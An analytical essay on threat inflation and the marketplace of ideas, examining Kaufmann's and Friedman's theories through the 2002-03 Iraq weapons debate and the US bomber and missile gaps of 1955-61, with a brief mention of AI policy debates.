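# How public debate corrects or amplifies inflated claims about dangerous new technologies

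## What threat inflation is, and why open debate might or might not correct it

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than disinterested experts would judge it on the evidence available at the time. Scholars of American foreign policy use the term in a field where officials and their critics have long argued over what a rival might do with a new weapon. Accusations of threat inflation are now also made in arguments about artificial intelligence. Appeals to fear are an ordinary part of politics, and Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes a long bipartisan tradition of them in the United States, citing China and climate change as examples.

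People who expect public debate to stop exaggerated warnings usually rely on the theory of the marketplace of ideas, which holds that open competition between arguments weeds out false or self-serving claims. When an official exaggerates, a newspaper, an opposition party or an independent expert checks the claim, and people stop believing it before the country acts on it. Yet Americans publicly debated whether to invade Iraq for months in 2002 and 2003, and the country went to war with most of its citizens believing in dangers for which the evidence was poor or absent. Scholars have been trying to explain that failure ever since.

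### Telling inflation from caution

Intelligence about an adversary is nearly always ambiguous, and an official who plans for the bad end of a plausible range is only doing the job. So a definition has to separate inflation from prudence. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four tests, and a claim that meets any one of them counts as inflated:

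- The claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible.
- The speaker makes worst-case assertions, consistently, about several matters of fact that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker applies a double standard to evidence, accepting weak reports of danger and dismissing stronger reports against it.
- The argument is circular. Kaufmann's example is the use of Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as proof that he had weapons, and of the weapons as proof of his intentions.

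The test about worst-case assertions is the least obvious and perhaps the most useful, because an outsider can apply it without secret information. Suppose four unrelated questions about an adversary each have a one-in-four chance of the worst answer. All four will have the worst answer about once in 256 times. An analyst who reports the worst answer to all four probably decided on the conclusion first.

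A later edited volume, Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), defines threat inflation more briefly, as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat, in scope and urgency, than disinterested analysis would justify. The benchmark is the same as Kaufmann's, but "effort" adds intention and "elites" limits who can inflate a threat. Kaufmann's tests are easier to use because they apply to the claim and the handling of evidence, so a sincere believer can fail them and nobody has to establish what the speaker intended. Both definitions share the weakness of needing disinterested experts, because on many security questions nearly everyone who knows enough to judge works for somebody with a stake in the answer.

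Whether a claim was inflated does not depend on whether the danger turned out to be real. Before inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, many experts thought it likely that the country had active chemical and biological weapons programmes. They were probably wrong. But Iraq had possessed such weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had not cooperated with United Nations inspectors between 1991 and 1998, so calling the programmes likely was a fair reading of the evidence.

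A warning can also inflate a danger without saying anything false. In "Alarums and Excursions", a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Benjamin H. Friedman imagines someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The speaker leaves out that an avalanche is very unlikely on the New Hampshire slope. Friedman regards this as a standard technique of American leaders. It is a form of worst-case reasoning, which treats what an adversary or a technology could do as what it will do, without giving a probability.

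Other warnings can look inflated later because they led people to remove the threat. Concern about Iraqi weapons led to the inspections of the 1990s. Inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme, and Hussein apparently gave up the chemical and biological ones because he feared the consequences of discovery. The original concern was therefore part of the reason searchers found no weapons in 2003, though a searcher might conclude from their absence that the concern had been foolish.

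### The case for debate

The political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera are the main sources for the view that democracies are good at rejecting bad arguments for war. Their reasoning relies on the median voter, an idea Kaufmann traces to Anthony Downs. If voters are ranked on a single scale, say from least to most willing to fight, no side can win a majority without the voter in the middle, so politicians compete for that voter's support. The middle voter bears the burden of a war in taxes and perhaps in lives, and gains little from one that mainly benefits an arms maker or a colonial lobby. That voter therefore has good reason to examine the arguments for war, and open debate provides the means to do so. Politicians who expect this scrutiny may never make the bad argument.

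The argument that open debate corrects errors has a weaker and a stronger version. Kaufmann points out in a footnote that Snyder claimed only that democracies correct their errors quickly in response to experience. The logic of the median voter implies the stronger version, that debate keeps errors from taking hold. Kaufmann adds that nobody can meaningfully quantify either one. The difference matters a good deal when the error is a war, because a country that learns only from experience will already have fought the war before it corrects the error.

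A second argument that open debate corrects inflated threats does not depend on attentive voters. James Madison argued in the tenth *Federalist* paper that in a large republic one faction would check another. Friedman gives the modern version. If the army exaggerates an enemy's strength to get money for more soldiers, the air force may correct the record because it fears the money will come out of its own budget. An exporter might play down a foreign threat because sanctions would shut it out of a market. On this view, correction requires an opposing interest, meaning an organised party that gains from showing a threat claim to be false and has the resources to do so.

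### Why the other side may not turn up

Friedman objects that the opposing interest usually does not exist for threats to national security. He builds on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which says that when a good benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it, most people leave that work to others. An accurate public understanding of danger is a good of this kind.

Cost is the other half of the argument. If a needless weapon costs $3.3 billion in a country of 330 million people, each person loses ten dollars. To find out whether the weapon was needless, a citizen would have to learn about foreign missiles, and no one does that for ten dollars. The manufacturer, the service that will operate the weapon and the member of Congress whose district will build it stand to gain far more, so they gather the information, hire the experts and explain the danger to everybody else.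 Les Aspin, whom Friedman quotes on the military-industrial complex, said of the result, "On the other side, there is no other side."

National security should be more prone to threat inflation than other subjects because security information is so hard to get. Hardly anyone outside government can count foreign missiles, a difficulty that was central to the missile gap of the late 1950s. The public therefore hears about threats mostly from governments and from analysts with ties to them.

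How strongly a country reacts should depend on who would pay for the remedy and who would profit from it, more than on the size of the danger. Friedman distinguishes four situations:

| | A few bear the costs | The costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few receive the benefits** | Controversy, and a balanced response | An expensive and aggressive response |
| **The benefits spread over many** | Little response | An indifferent response |

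Friedman's theory covers neglected threats as well as exaggerated ones. Most discussion of threat inflation concerns the top right of the table, where defence spending usually sits, but the bottom left deserves as much attention. There, a remedy would hurt a few organised parties badly and help everyone else a little, so Friedman expects the country to do little about the danger, however real it is. Strict limits on a handful of AI companies would be a remedy of this type.

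Friedman also expects public fear to lag behind events. When an old threat fades, the agencies, contractors and institutes that grew up around it keep promoting it or find another like it, and may promote it harder as their position weakens. New dangers lack promoters, because a military service will not advertise a threat that would require it to change the settled way of working on which its members have built careers. Friedman's civilian example is the Drug Enforcement Administration, which he says exists because the Federal Bureau of Investigation was reluctant to chase drug criminals.

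In his account, contractors say little about threats in public, because everyone can see their bias, and pay others to do it. Think-tank analysts want government jobs or Pentagon contracts and learn which subjects to avoid. Foreign governments describe their own enemies as America's. Reporters depend on official sources, so they find doubts to report mainly when officials disagree. Presidents have little time and limited power over the bureaucracy, so they mostly repeat what the agencies say unless they want to cut the military budget or end a war.

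Debate should become more balanced when responding to a claimed threat burdens particular people. Men who faced the draft for Vietnam informed themselves about the war and tended to oppose it. Tight budgets have a similar effect because the armed services must compete with each other and with health care for money. An unpopular war also makes politicians warier of the next one.

The theory is plausible and doesn't require a conspiracy. But Friedman wants military restraint and caps on defence spending, so he has a side in the dispute he describes. Also, a warning isn't false just because someone gains from it. An air force that would benefit from a missile scare may still be right about the missiles. Readers can use the theory to predict where exaggeration is likely, but whether a particular claim is exaggerated depends on the evidence for it.

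### Iraq, 2002-03

The administration of George W. Bush claimed that Saddam Hussein was so reckless that the United States could not deter him, that he was cooperating with al-Qaeda and had helped with the attacks of 11 September 2001, that he was close to having a nuclear weapon, and that he already held chemical and biological weapons. Kaufmann compares each claim with what people inside and outside the government knew before the war.

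The US intelligence agencies disagreed with the White House about whether Hussein could be deterred. Their National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, an agreed written judgement with dissents noted, concluded that he was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. The best argument on the other side came from the analyst Kenneth Pollack, whose book won over many moderates and liberals who did not trust the administration. Pollack listed seven decisions that he thought showed Hussein was almost suicidally rash. Kaufmann reviews them and finds that none strongly supports this view. He is rather generous to Hussein in places, since a careful leader would not usually invade two neighbours within ten years. But the administration needed to show that Hussein was willing to invite the destruction of his own country, and misjudging Iran or Kuwait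 falls far short of that.

The claim that Iraq was linked to 11 September rested on an alleged meeting in Prague between the hijacker Mohammed Atta and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The report came from a single Czech informant, whom Czech intelligence did not think credible. The FBI and the CIA concluded that no such meeting had taken place. Vice President Dick Cheney still called the report credible in September 2002.

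The nuclear claim was the most serious, and the one outsiders could check best, because uranium enrichment plants are large and hard to move. In the autumn of 2002 the CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to make enough material for one bomb. British intelligence estimated at least five years if sanctions ended, and thought Iraq could not do it while they remained effective. The administration's main new evidence was an Iraqi order for 120,000 aluminium tubes, which it said were really suited only to uranium centrifuges. Independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, replied that Iraq had abandoned that alloy for centrifuges before 1991, that the coating was wrong, and that the tubes matched casings Iraq had used in its artillery for fifteen years. IAEA inspectors then spent almost four months in Iraq with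 essentially free access. By 7 March 2003 they had visited 141 sites and reported no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

Chemical and biological weapons are easier to hide, and one could reasonably doubt either that Iraq had them or that it didn't, but officials expressed no doubt. Bush stated in September 2002 that Iraq possessed such weapons, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had said in a report then in circulation that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons.

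Kaufmann concludes that the administration's case meets all four of his tests, and it is hard to disagree. The clearest is the double standard in how the administration weighed one discredited informant against a few months of inspections. But his further claim that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies goes too far. Kaufmann himself lists the October estimate's key judgements among the places where the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges appeared, and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected that theory only in a dissent. Some of the agencies' work was wrong, even if, as he argues, officials had pressed analysts to produce it.

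The administration's public campaign for invading Iraq worked. In polls in late 2002, between 70 and 90 per cent of Americans said they expected Hussein to attack the United States sooner or later with weapons of mass destruction, and between 45 and 66 per cent believed he had helped the September 11 attackers. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002, when the campaign began, to 66 per cent by March 2003. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and according to Kaufmann, none questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat.

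The threat from Iraq was inflated despite public debate. *Deliberating Preventive War* (Payne, 2005) recounts that Bush wrote to members of Congress in September 2002 that he welcomed discussion, and that Congress spent nearly a week debating whether to authorize war that autumn. A month after the letter, Bush told the country that it could not wait for final proof that might arrive as "a mushroom cloud". A listener could agree that a nuclear attack would be terrible without learning how likely one was.

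### Kaufmann's five causes

Kaufmann gives five reasons why all this debate corrected so little. The first is that the administration changed the question. Until 2002 the issue had been whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and most experts thought it could. The administration asked instead whether Americans could risk a direct attack on their own cities.

The median-voter argument assumes that voters' preferences fall along a single scale. Kaufmann, citing a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, notes that when voters care about two things at once and have three or more options, no majority system can reliably combine their preferences into a will of the majority, and whoever chooses the question has room to choose the outcome. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters want to contain Iraq and 40 want to overthrow its government. The 40 lose, so they raise the new question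 of whether to strike first at a man who may attack American cities. If 38 of the 40 and 20 of the 60 say yes, 58 voters now support war, although the same 60 people still prefer containment on the old question. This can happen without anyone changing a settled opinion, as long as the new issue seems more important than the old one. It is easier in foreign policy, where most people have few settled opinions.

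The White House also controls information, since only it has access to everything the intelligence agencies know and it can choose what to release. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, it published part of the October 2002 estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department's view of the tubes, until July 2003. Officials also used the testimony of Hussein Kamel, a defector who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, to show that Iraq had lied to inspectors, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war.

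Kaufmann's third cause is the authority advantage, the extra credence a speaker gets from office or privileged access, whatever the quality of the argument. Payne attributes it to officials' job titles and their access to classified material, which critics cannot see and so cannot answer. A president can use this advantage to set the subject, so that opponents rebut him point by point and never tell their own story. Officials can also use it to disparage better-informed outsiders, as Cheney did in March 2003 when he said the head of the IAEA was wrong. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the international inspectors by 52 per cent to 36. Officials can even give some force to discredited claims by continuing to repeat them.

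The fourth cause was the weakness of the institutions that should have pushed back. The new question split the Democrats, many of whom also feared looking soft. Experts disagreed in public, and committed think tanks could always find someone of apparently equal standing to contradict a critic. Of 393 sources counted in two weeks of network television news in early 2003, more than half were US officials and only 4 per cent were Americans who voiced scepticism. Gershkoff and Kushner (2005), in *Shaping Public Opinion*, found that Bush's speeches consistently connected Iraq with 11 September and that *New York Times* coverage of the speeches contained almost no debate over the connection.

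The fifth cause is the shock of the attacks, which made another attack seem plausible and made people less sceptical of anything offered as protection.

Friedman's theory fits this history only partly. In his theory, presidents echo the security agencies, but in Kaufmann's account the White House put pressure on analysts, who kept objecting. The parties with a stake were officials who had wanted a new government in Baghdad since early 2001, and Iraqi exiles whom the United States was paying for intelligence and who stood to gain from Hussein's fall. The missing opponent does fit the theory. There was no draft, the war's burdens were in the future, and officials said that the occupation would be short and cheap.

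### Was it the presidency or the shock?

The order of Kaufmann's causes matters because the first four are permanent features of American government and the last is not. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005), which appeared in *International Security*, as Kaufmann's article had, sets out competing explanations. Ronald Krebs thinks that 11 September was the main cause and that the powers of the presidency mattered little.

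Krebs argues that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and after the attacks everyone could recall one. Fear also moved their attention from what was probable to what was possible. Even the administration thought an Iraqi strike on an American city was unlikely, but people could now picture it. Krebs says that most Democrats were never convinced but kept quiet because of what he calls rhetorical coercion, meaning that the attacks had left them with no reply that an audience would accept. Calling Hussein a minor figure would have contradicted years of policy by both parties, and saying he was probably not building a bomb would not have outweighed the possibility that he was.

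Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, mostly agrees with Krebs in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), but raises two good objections. First, Krebs assumes that politicians and the public respond to different psychological pressures, when Democrats may simply have been frightened too. Second, it is easy to argue in a circle by concluding from the opposition's failure that it could not have succeeded. Better organisation or a different argument might have worked, though no one can test that now.

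In his 2004 article, Kaufmann gives the executive the main role. He grants that the attacks helped, but says it is hard to tell whether the war needed them, and that an administration able to use them against a country that had no part in them could probably have used some other event. He also reports polling figures that pose a problem for Krebs's argument. Support for an invasion was as high as 74 per cent in November 2001, fell steadily to about 50 per cent in August 2002 as the attacks receded, and rose again only when the administration began its campaign. Shock alone would explain the decline but not the later rise. Krebs could answer that the attacks had changed which arguments would work, so the campaign that succeeded in 2002 would have failed in 2000. That may well be true, but then the attacks and the campaign were both necessary, and the disagreement is about emphasis.

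Cramer (2007), in *Militarized Patriotism*, argues that neither executive power nor public fear explains the Iraq case. Huber, in *Sleepwalking Democrats and American Public Support for President Bush's Attack on Iraq*, instead blames the Democrats in Congress, starting from the fact that citizens of other Western democracies were much more sceptical than Americans. This comparison is useful, but it does not show which explanation is right, because those countries had different governments and oppositions and had not suffered the September 11 attacks. Kaufmann himself says that one case cannot show whether Iraq was typical.

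Correction was slow. David Kay, who led the American search for weapons, said in January 2004 that he did not think the stockpiles had existed. In polls between February and April of that year, 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the war. Approval of Bush's handling of the war had dropped from 71 per cent to between 41 and 46, but Kaufmann attributes that to casualties and continuing resistance, since belief in the original reasons for the war had hardly changed. He says a lasting public reluctance to start more such wars would count in favour of the marketplace of ideas, and Friedman later reported a strong shift of that kind after Iraq and Afghanistan. The case therefore gives some support to Snyder's modest claim that democracies learn from experience, but not to the stronger claim.

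### Four questions for other cases

Kaufmann ended by asking for comparison across many episodes. A meaningful comparison requires asking the same questions about each episode, and the Iraq dispute suggests four.

A claim about a threat has to be judged against the evidence available when people made it. Judging it by what happened later would make false alarms look dishonest and disasters look predictable.

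Critics who cannot see the photographs or run the test themselves can only say that the case for a threat is unproven, and in 2002 that was not enough to correct the inflated claims.

Some people and organizations gain money, power, votes or standing if the public believes a warning, and others gain if the public disbelieves it. According to Friedman's account, those who gain from disbelief will be strongest where the burden of the remedy would fall on a few people.

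Sometimes a dispute about a threat is settled by an independent test, a check by people who did not make the claim and do not depend on those who did. How useful the test is depends on when the result arrives. The IAEA gave its finding on Iraq's nuclear programme twelve days before the war began.

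## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955-1961

Unlike inspectors in Iraq, American officials in the 1950s could not visit suspected sites in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government closed most of the country to foreigners, and for most of the decade the West had no spy with access to the missile programme. Officials had to use fragmentary evidence to estimate how many nuclear weapons the Soviets could deliver across an ocean, and twice their estimates were far too high. In the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, they believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers. In the "missile gap" that followed, they expected it to lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another and that no defence of the time could stop.

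The government has since declassified the main estimates, so readers can trace both errors forecast by forecast. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a joint collection from the CIA and the Kennedy Library, also reprints two detailed accounts: a once-secret history of the missile dispute by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter from the journalist Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Kaplan criticizes the air force much more harshly than the CIA analysts do.

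### The air show and the factory

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow watched ten Bisons fly past, then nine more, then another nine. The Bison was a new four-engined jet that seemed to perform almost as well as the American B-52. US Air Force intelligence assumed that the attachés had seen about half of the existing planes and concluded that the Soviets were building them much faster than anyone had thought. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the period, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft around the reviewing stand more than once, and those ten were probably all they had. Kaplan treats this account as later, unconfirmed speculation.

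The air show mattered less than the production estimates it seemed to support. The Soviets built the Bison at the Fili plant in Moscow, where the attachés could see only the outside of the buildings and the finished planes taking off. Analysts measured the plant's floor space from aerial photographs that the Germans had taken during the Second World War, and calculated how many bombers an efficient manager could build there. They applied the "learning curve", an American industry rule for how quickly output rises as a factory gains experience. They also assumed that the plant ran two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second plant once the first reached peak output.

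The intelligence agencies also reasoned from what they thought the Soviets wanted. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to attack all the important bases and cities in the United States. Assumptions about Soviet production led to about the same number by the early 1960s. So the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate forecast 500 bombers within four or five years, and the air force at one point expected 600 to 800 Bisons. In 1954 the agencies had forecast about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

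The match between the two calculations was weak evidence, though it looked like confirmation. Analysts who already believe that an enemy needs 500 bombers will readily assume two shifts and a second factory.

In an estimate of March 1956, the agencies warned that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and that they could not say with confidence that the Soviets would have the forces described for 1959. They also noted that the Soviet Union might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

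### Planes in batches of five

Under the rules of the time, the armed services produced the intelligence on Soviet forces and the CIA kept to economics and science. Edward Proctor, who ran the CIA's economic division, got the bomber data by offering to estimate Soviet military spending. His staff knew from other industries how much they could learn from serial numbers, and they began reading the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs.

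The air force had assumed that the Fili plant built Bisons in batches of ten. Proctor's analysts saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never one ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each plane had left the factory. The gap between planes 24 and 31 was about as long as the gap between planes 22 and 24, which left no time to build planes 25 to 29. The Soviets were therefore building in batches of five, at roughly half the assumed rate. If that was right, the factory was not working at full capacity, and perhaps the Soviets didn't want 500 bombers.

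Air force officers replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the air show, the floor space and what they believed about Soviet intentions. Army intelligence sided with the CIA. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, hesitated because the air force supplied nearly all the data on Soviet bombers and the CIA had endorsed air force estimates for years.

In July 1956, during this argument, the CIA began flying the U-2, a spy plane with a very good long-range camera, over Soviet territory. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, although some popular accounts describe a flight that found 30 on a single airfield. The White House used the pictures to turn down air force requests for more B-52s. But when the CIA circulated revised production figures in November, it did not reveal their source, and the dispute in Congress continued.

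Official estimates of the Soviet bomber force came down slowly. According to the CIA history, the agencies overstated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. A CIA memorandum, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, suggested an interim figure of somewhat fewer than 50 Bisons and 50 Bears (a propeller-driven heavy bomber) in operational units. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which the president's son wrote for the White House, notes that the 1957 estimate reported production below the 1956 forecast, and that the 1958 estimate concluded that the Soviets had probably given up on a rapid build-up with those models. In the end, the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

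Kaplan writes that the CIA's economists had the better evidence, but that the air force stopped resisting it only when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Everyone could now agree that the Soviets had skipped bombers because they were building missiles. The belief that the Soviets wanted a force that could disarm the United States survived, with missiles in place of bombers.

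### Five hundred missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, and Sputnik followed on 4 October. In November, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

There was no solid evidence for the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs. In Kaplan's account, air force intelligence essentially took the old bomber forecast and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs". The repeated number could be a coincidence, but the analysts did not get it by studying missile factories, because they lacked enough data on factory floor space until 1958. They then applied the same floor-space and learning-curve method that had failed for the Bison, and the result roughly matched their existing number.

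The Gaither Report reached President Eisenhower in the same month. He had asked a committee of prominent outsiders, first chaired by Rowan Gaither, to study civil defence, and they widened the study to the whole nuclear balance. The report warned that a Soviet missile attack could destroy the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the force meant to retaliate for any attack. The report proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. The committee relied on the intelligence forecasts and had no way of knowing how little evidence supported them.

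Much of the committee's reasoning came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the air force. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter brought the argument to a wider audience in January 1959 with a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He argued that deterrence depends on what survives a surprise attack, not on how the two sides' missile totals compare. This was a good argument, and it held even if the Soviets did not have more missiles than the United States, provided they had enough to hit most SAC bases. Wohlstetter relied on the same forecasts as everybody else for that assumption.

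After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, so RAND received only the air force's figures. Its analysts checked whether their conclusions still held if the Soviets attacked with only 250 missiles, or only 150, unaware that some intelligence agencies would soon be predicting 50.

### Six tests

By the summer of 1958 the CIA's scientists had noticed that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs and had not fired one for some time. Air force officers suspected that the CIA was missing tests or hiding them. The story reached Thomas Lanphier, a war hero who was now assistant to the president of Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. Lanphier took it to his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri.

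Symington and Lanphier met Dulles in August and told him his staff were misleading him. Dulles asked Earl McFarland, an air force colonel who chaired a committee of missile specialists from several agencies, to look into it. McFarland found nothing to support the claim. His committee thought Lanphier's sources had probably counted medium-range missiles, which an American radar in Turkey could also detect.

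Lanphier then said that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could call it reliable. If the Soviets had fired only six, they could not have 100 in service by 1959 or 1960, so either the count of tests or the national estimate was wrong. Lanphier meant this as an argument against the count, but over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the estimate was wrong.

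Expert opinion moved the same way in August 1959, when a panel of scientists, engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the evidence. The panel had expected the Soviets to have carried out 30 to 40 missile tests by then, but they had carried out only 25. It therefore called the programme "deliberate", whereas the agencies had previously suspected a crash effort.

### An estimate full of footnotes

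In February 1960 the agencies issued their next major forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. They expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. Counting missiles on launchers was an improvement over counting missiles alone, since a missile cannot be fired without a launcher.

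The air force's figure for mid-1961, 185, was inside the agreed range, but it disagreed about later years. Its intelligence chief expected 640 by mid-1963 and 880 a year later, because he believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterrence. The army and navy favoured the bottom of the range, about 140 in mid-1961. Their prediction of only 50, which Kaplan places at this point, belongs to the next estimate, six months later. The services still disagreed about bombers as well. The air force expected the Soviet heavy bomber fleet to grow to 200 by 1963, while the army expected it to shrink to 75.

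The new forecast drew criticism before it was published. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, and explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build, as they had before. This change moved away from worst-case reasoning and improved the forecasts, but to a suspicious senator the administration seemed to have changed its method to get a smaller number. Lyndon Johnson opened a secret Senate hearing on 29 January by saying he meant to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles defended the estimate until after 5:30 that afternoon, with little success.

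Dulles was angry about the hearing and responded by putting about 30 analysts on a task force under Proctor. He also ordered every agency to share its evidence with the others. The air force had withheld a long list of suspected launch sites, and Colonel McFarland had to demand it from his own service. By April a working group had reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none of the others probable, four possible, twelve undecided and the rest doubtful or negative.

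Proctor's deputy, Roland Inlow, worked out that a programme as large as the one in the estimates would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen any sign of them. This could have prompted a drastic revision. Yet in August 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site and still disagreed by a factor of more than three. For mid-1963, Dulles thought 400 launchers most likely, the air force 700, and the army and navy 200. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives their respective figures for mid-1961 as 150, 200 and 50. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. In the most perceptive, the army's intelligence chief argued that the lack of evidence was itself evidence, and that his colleagues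 were overestimating because they dismissed it as "insufficient".

### Who gained

Nearly everyone in the dispute had something to gain from a particular answer. A large Soviet striking force justified a large American one, and the air force would operate most of it. SAC's intelligence officers could argue that Soviet missiles required more American weapons, both to hit the missiles and to make up for the weapons they would destroy first. George Keegan, one of SAC's intelligence chiefs, gave briefings claiming that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The air force accepted proposals from RAND and the Gaither committee to disperse its bases and keep bombers constantly in the air, both of which meant more planes and faster replacement. But it successfully resisted their proposals for concrete shelters for the bombers it already had.

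The army and navy competed with the air force for money and gained from a low estimate. In Friedman's theory, such an opposing interest is usually missing in national security, but here the army and navy provided one, and they had access to secret intelligence. Their forecasts were closer to the truth than anyone else's but had little effect, partly because officials at the CIA and in the air force assumed that the two services were defending their budgets. The navy's record also counted against it, since the head of its intelligence office had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Judging claims by motive thus helped lead officials to discount the best available forecast.

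Convair wanted contracts for the Atlas, and Lanphier lobbied through Senator Symington and in private meetings, much as Friedman says contractors do. Symington had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, sat on the Armed Services Committee and wanted to be president. Johnson and John F. Kennedy also wanted to be president, and Parkinson and Potter list them too among the senators who supported the air force generals. Kennedy won the Democratic nomination in 1960 and campaigned on the charge that the Republicans had let the country fall behind. The charge helped a young candidate running against the party of Eisenhower, a famous general, and nobody outside a small group could disprove it.

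Joseph Alsop, a widely read newspaper columnist, promoted the idea of a gap for years. A columnist's standing depends on inside information, and the officials most willing to share it were the alarmed ones.

Soviet leaders also gained from the belief in a missile gap, at least for a while. Nikita Khrushchev's government was the only one that could have quickly disproved the gap, but from January 1957 it made its missile programme sound far more advanced than it was. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that it was turning them out like sausages. CIA analysts accepted the claim about mass production that June. Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers to accept a new settlement in Berlin, and exaggerating his missile force cost much less than building one.

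### What Eisenhower could not show

Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the missile gap. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates and told him that they had assumed a second Bison plant, which the Soviets never built, and production rates that turned out to be false. When Senator Symington brought Eisenhower a letter that August saying that the intelligence agencies were wrong, Eisenhower replied that the senator's sources could not know everything known at the top.

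He was referring to the U-2 and the radar in Turkey, and he would not tell Symington about either. The U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace, and openly admitting to them would have embarrassed both governments and probably ended the flights. According to Kaplan, no one in Congress knew about the plane. Critics therefore heard the president insist that there was no gap but saw no reason for his confidence, and they concluded that he was complacent or badly advised.

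This is almost the reverse of what happened over Iraq, where Kaufmann thinks control of secret information helped the White House win the argument. Eisenhower controlled more secret information than anyone and had commanded the Allied armies in Europe. But air force officers, who also spoke with authority on Soviet weapons, steadily leaked information to his opponents, and he could not answer without exposing his sources. The authority advantage helps most when a speaker wants to raise an alarm, because an audience may accept a warning on trust but find it harder to accept an unproven reassurance from someone who wants to hold down spending, as Eisenhower did.

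Eisenhower's evidence was also incomplete, partly because he had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The Soviets were protesting, and he hoped for an arms agreement. He allowed the flights again under political pressure. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers, whose route would have taken him over a suspected missile base at Plesetsk in the north. The plane was no longer a secret after that, but Eisenhower still could not prove his case, because the U-2 had never photographed enough of the country to show that the missiles were absent.

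He might have done more by telling the public that army and navy intelligence expected far fewer Soviet missiles than the air force did. Voters would at least have known that the alarming figure was one view among several. Kaplan says that nobody in the Senate knew how far the agencies disagreed. That is slightly overstated, because Dulles told the January 1960 hearing, in closed session, that the air force expected a larger Soviet force.

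### Satellites and a spy

To disprove the missile gap, someone had to show that the missiles did not exist anywhere in a country of more than eight million square miles. Suppose that the Soviets had 25 complexes of eight launchers each, scattered at random over the areas where they could be. A search of a tenth of those areas would miss every complex about 7% of the time, so an air force officer could still reasonably say that they were somewhere else. A search of half the areas would miss them all about once in 33 million times. The real search was not random, but the example shows why wide coverage mattered.

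Corona, the CIA's photographic satellite, provided that coverage. Eisenhower approved it in February 1958, and it first returned film in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. That mission produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, though with less detail. A mission in December took the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site.

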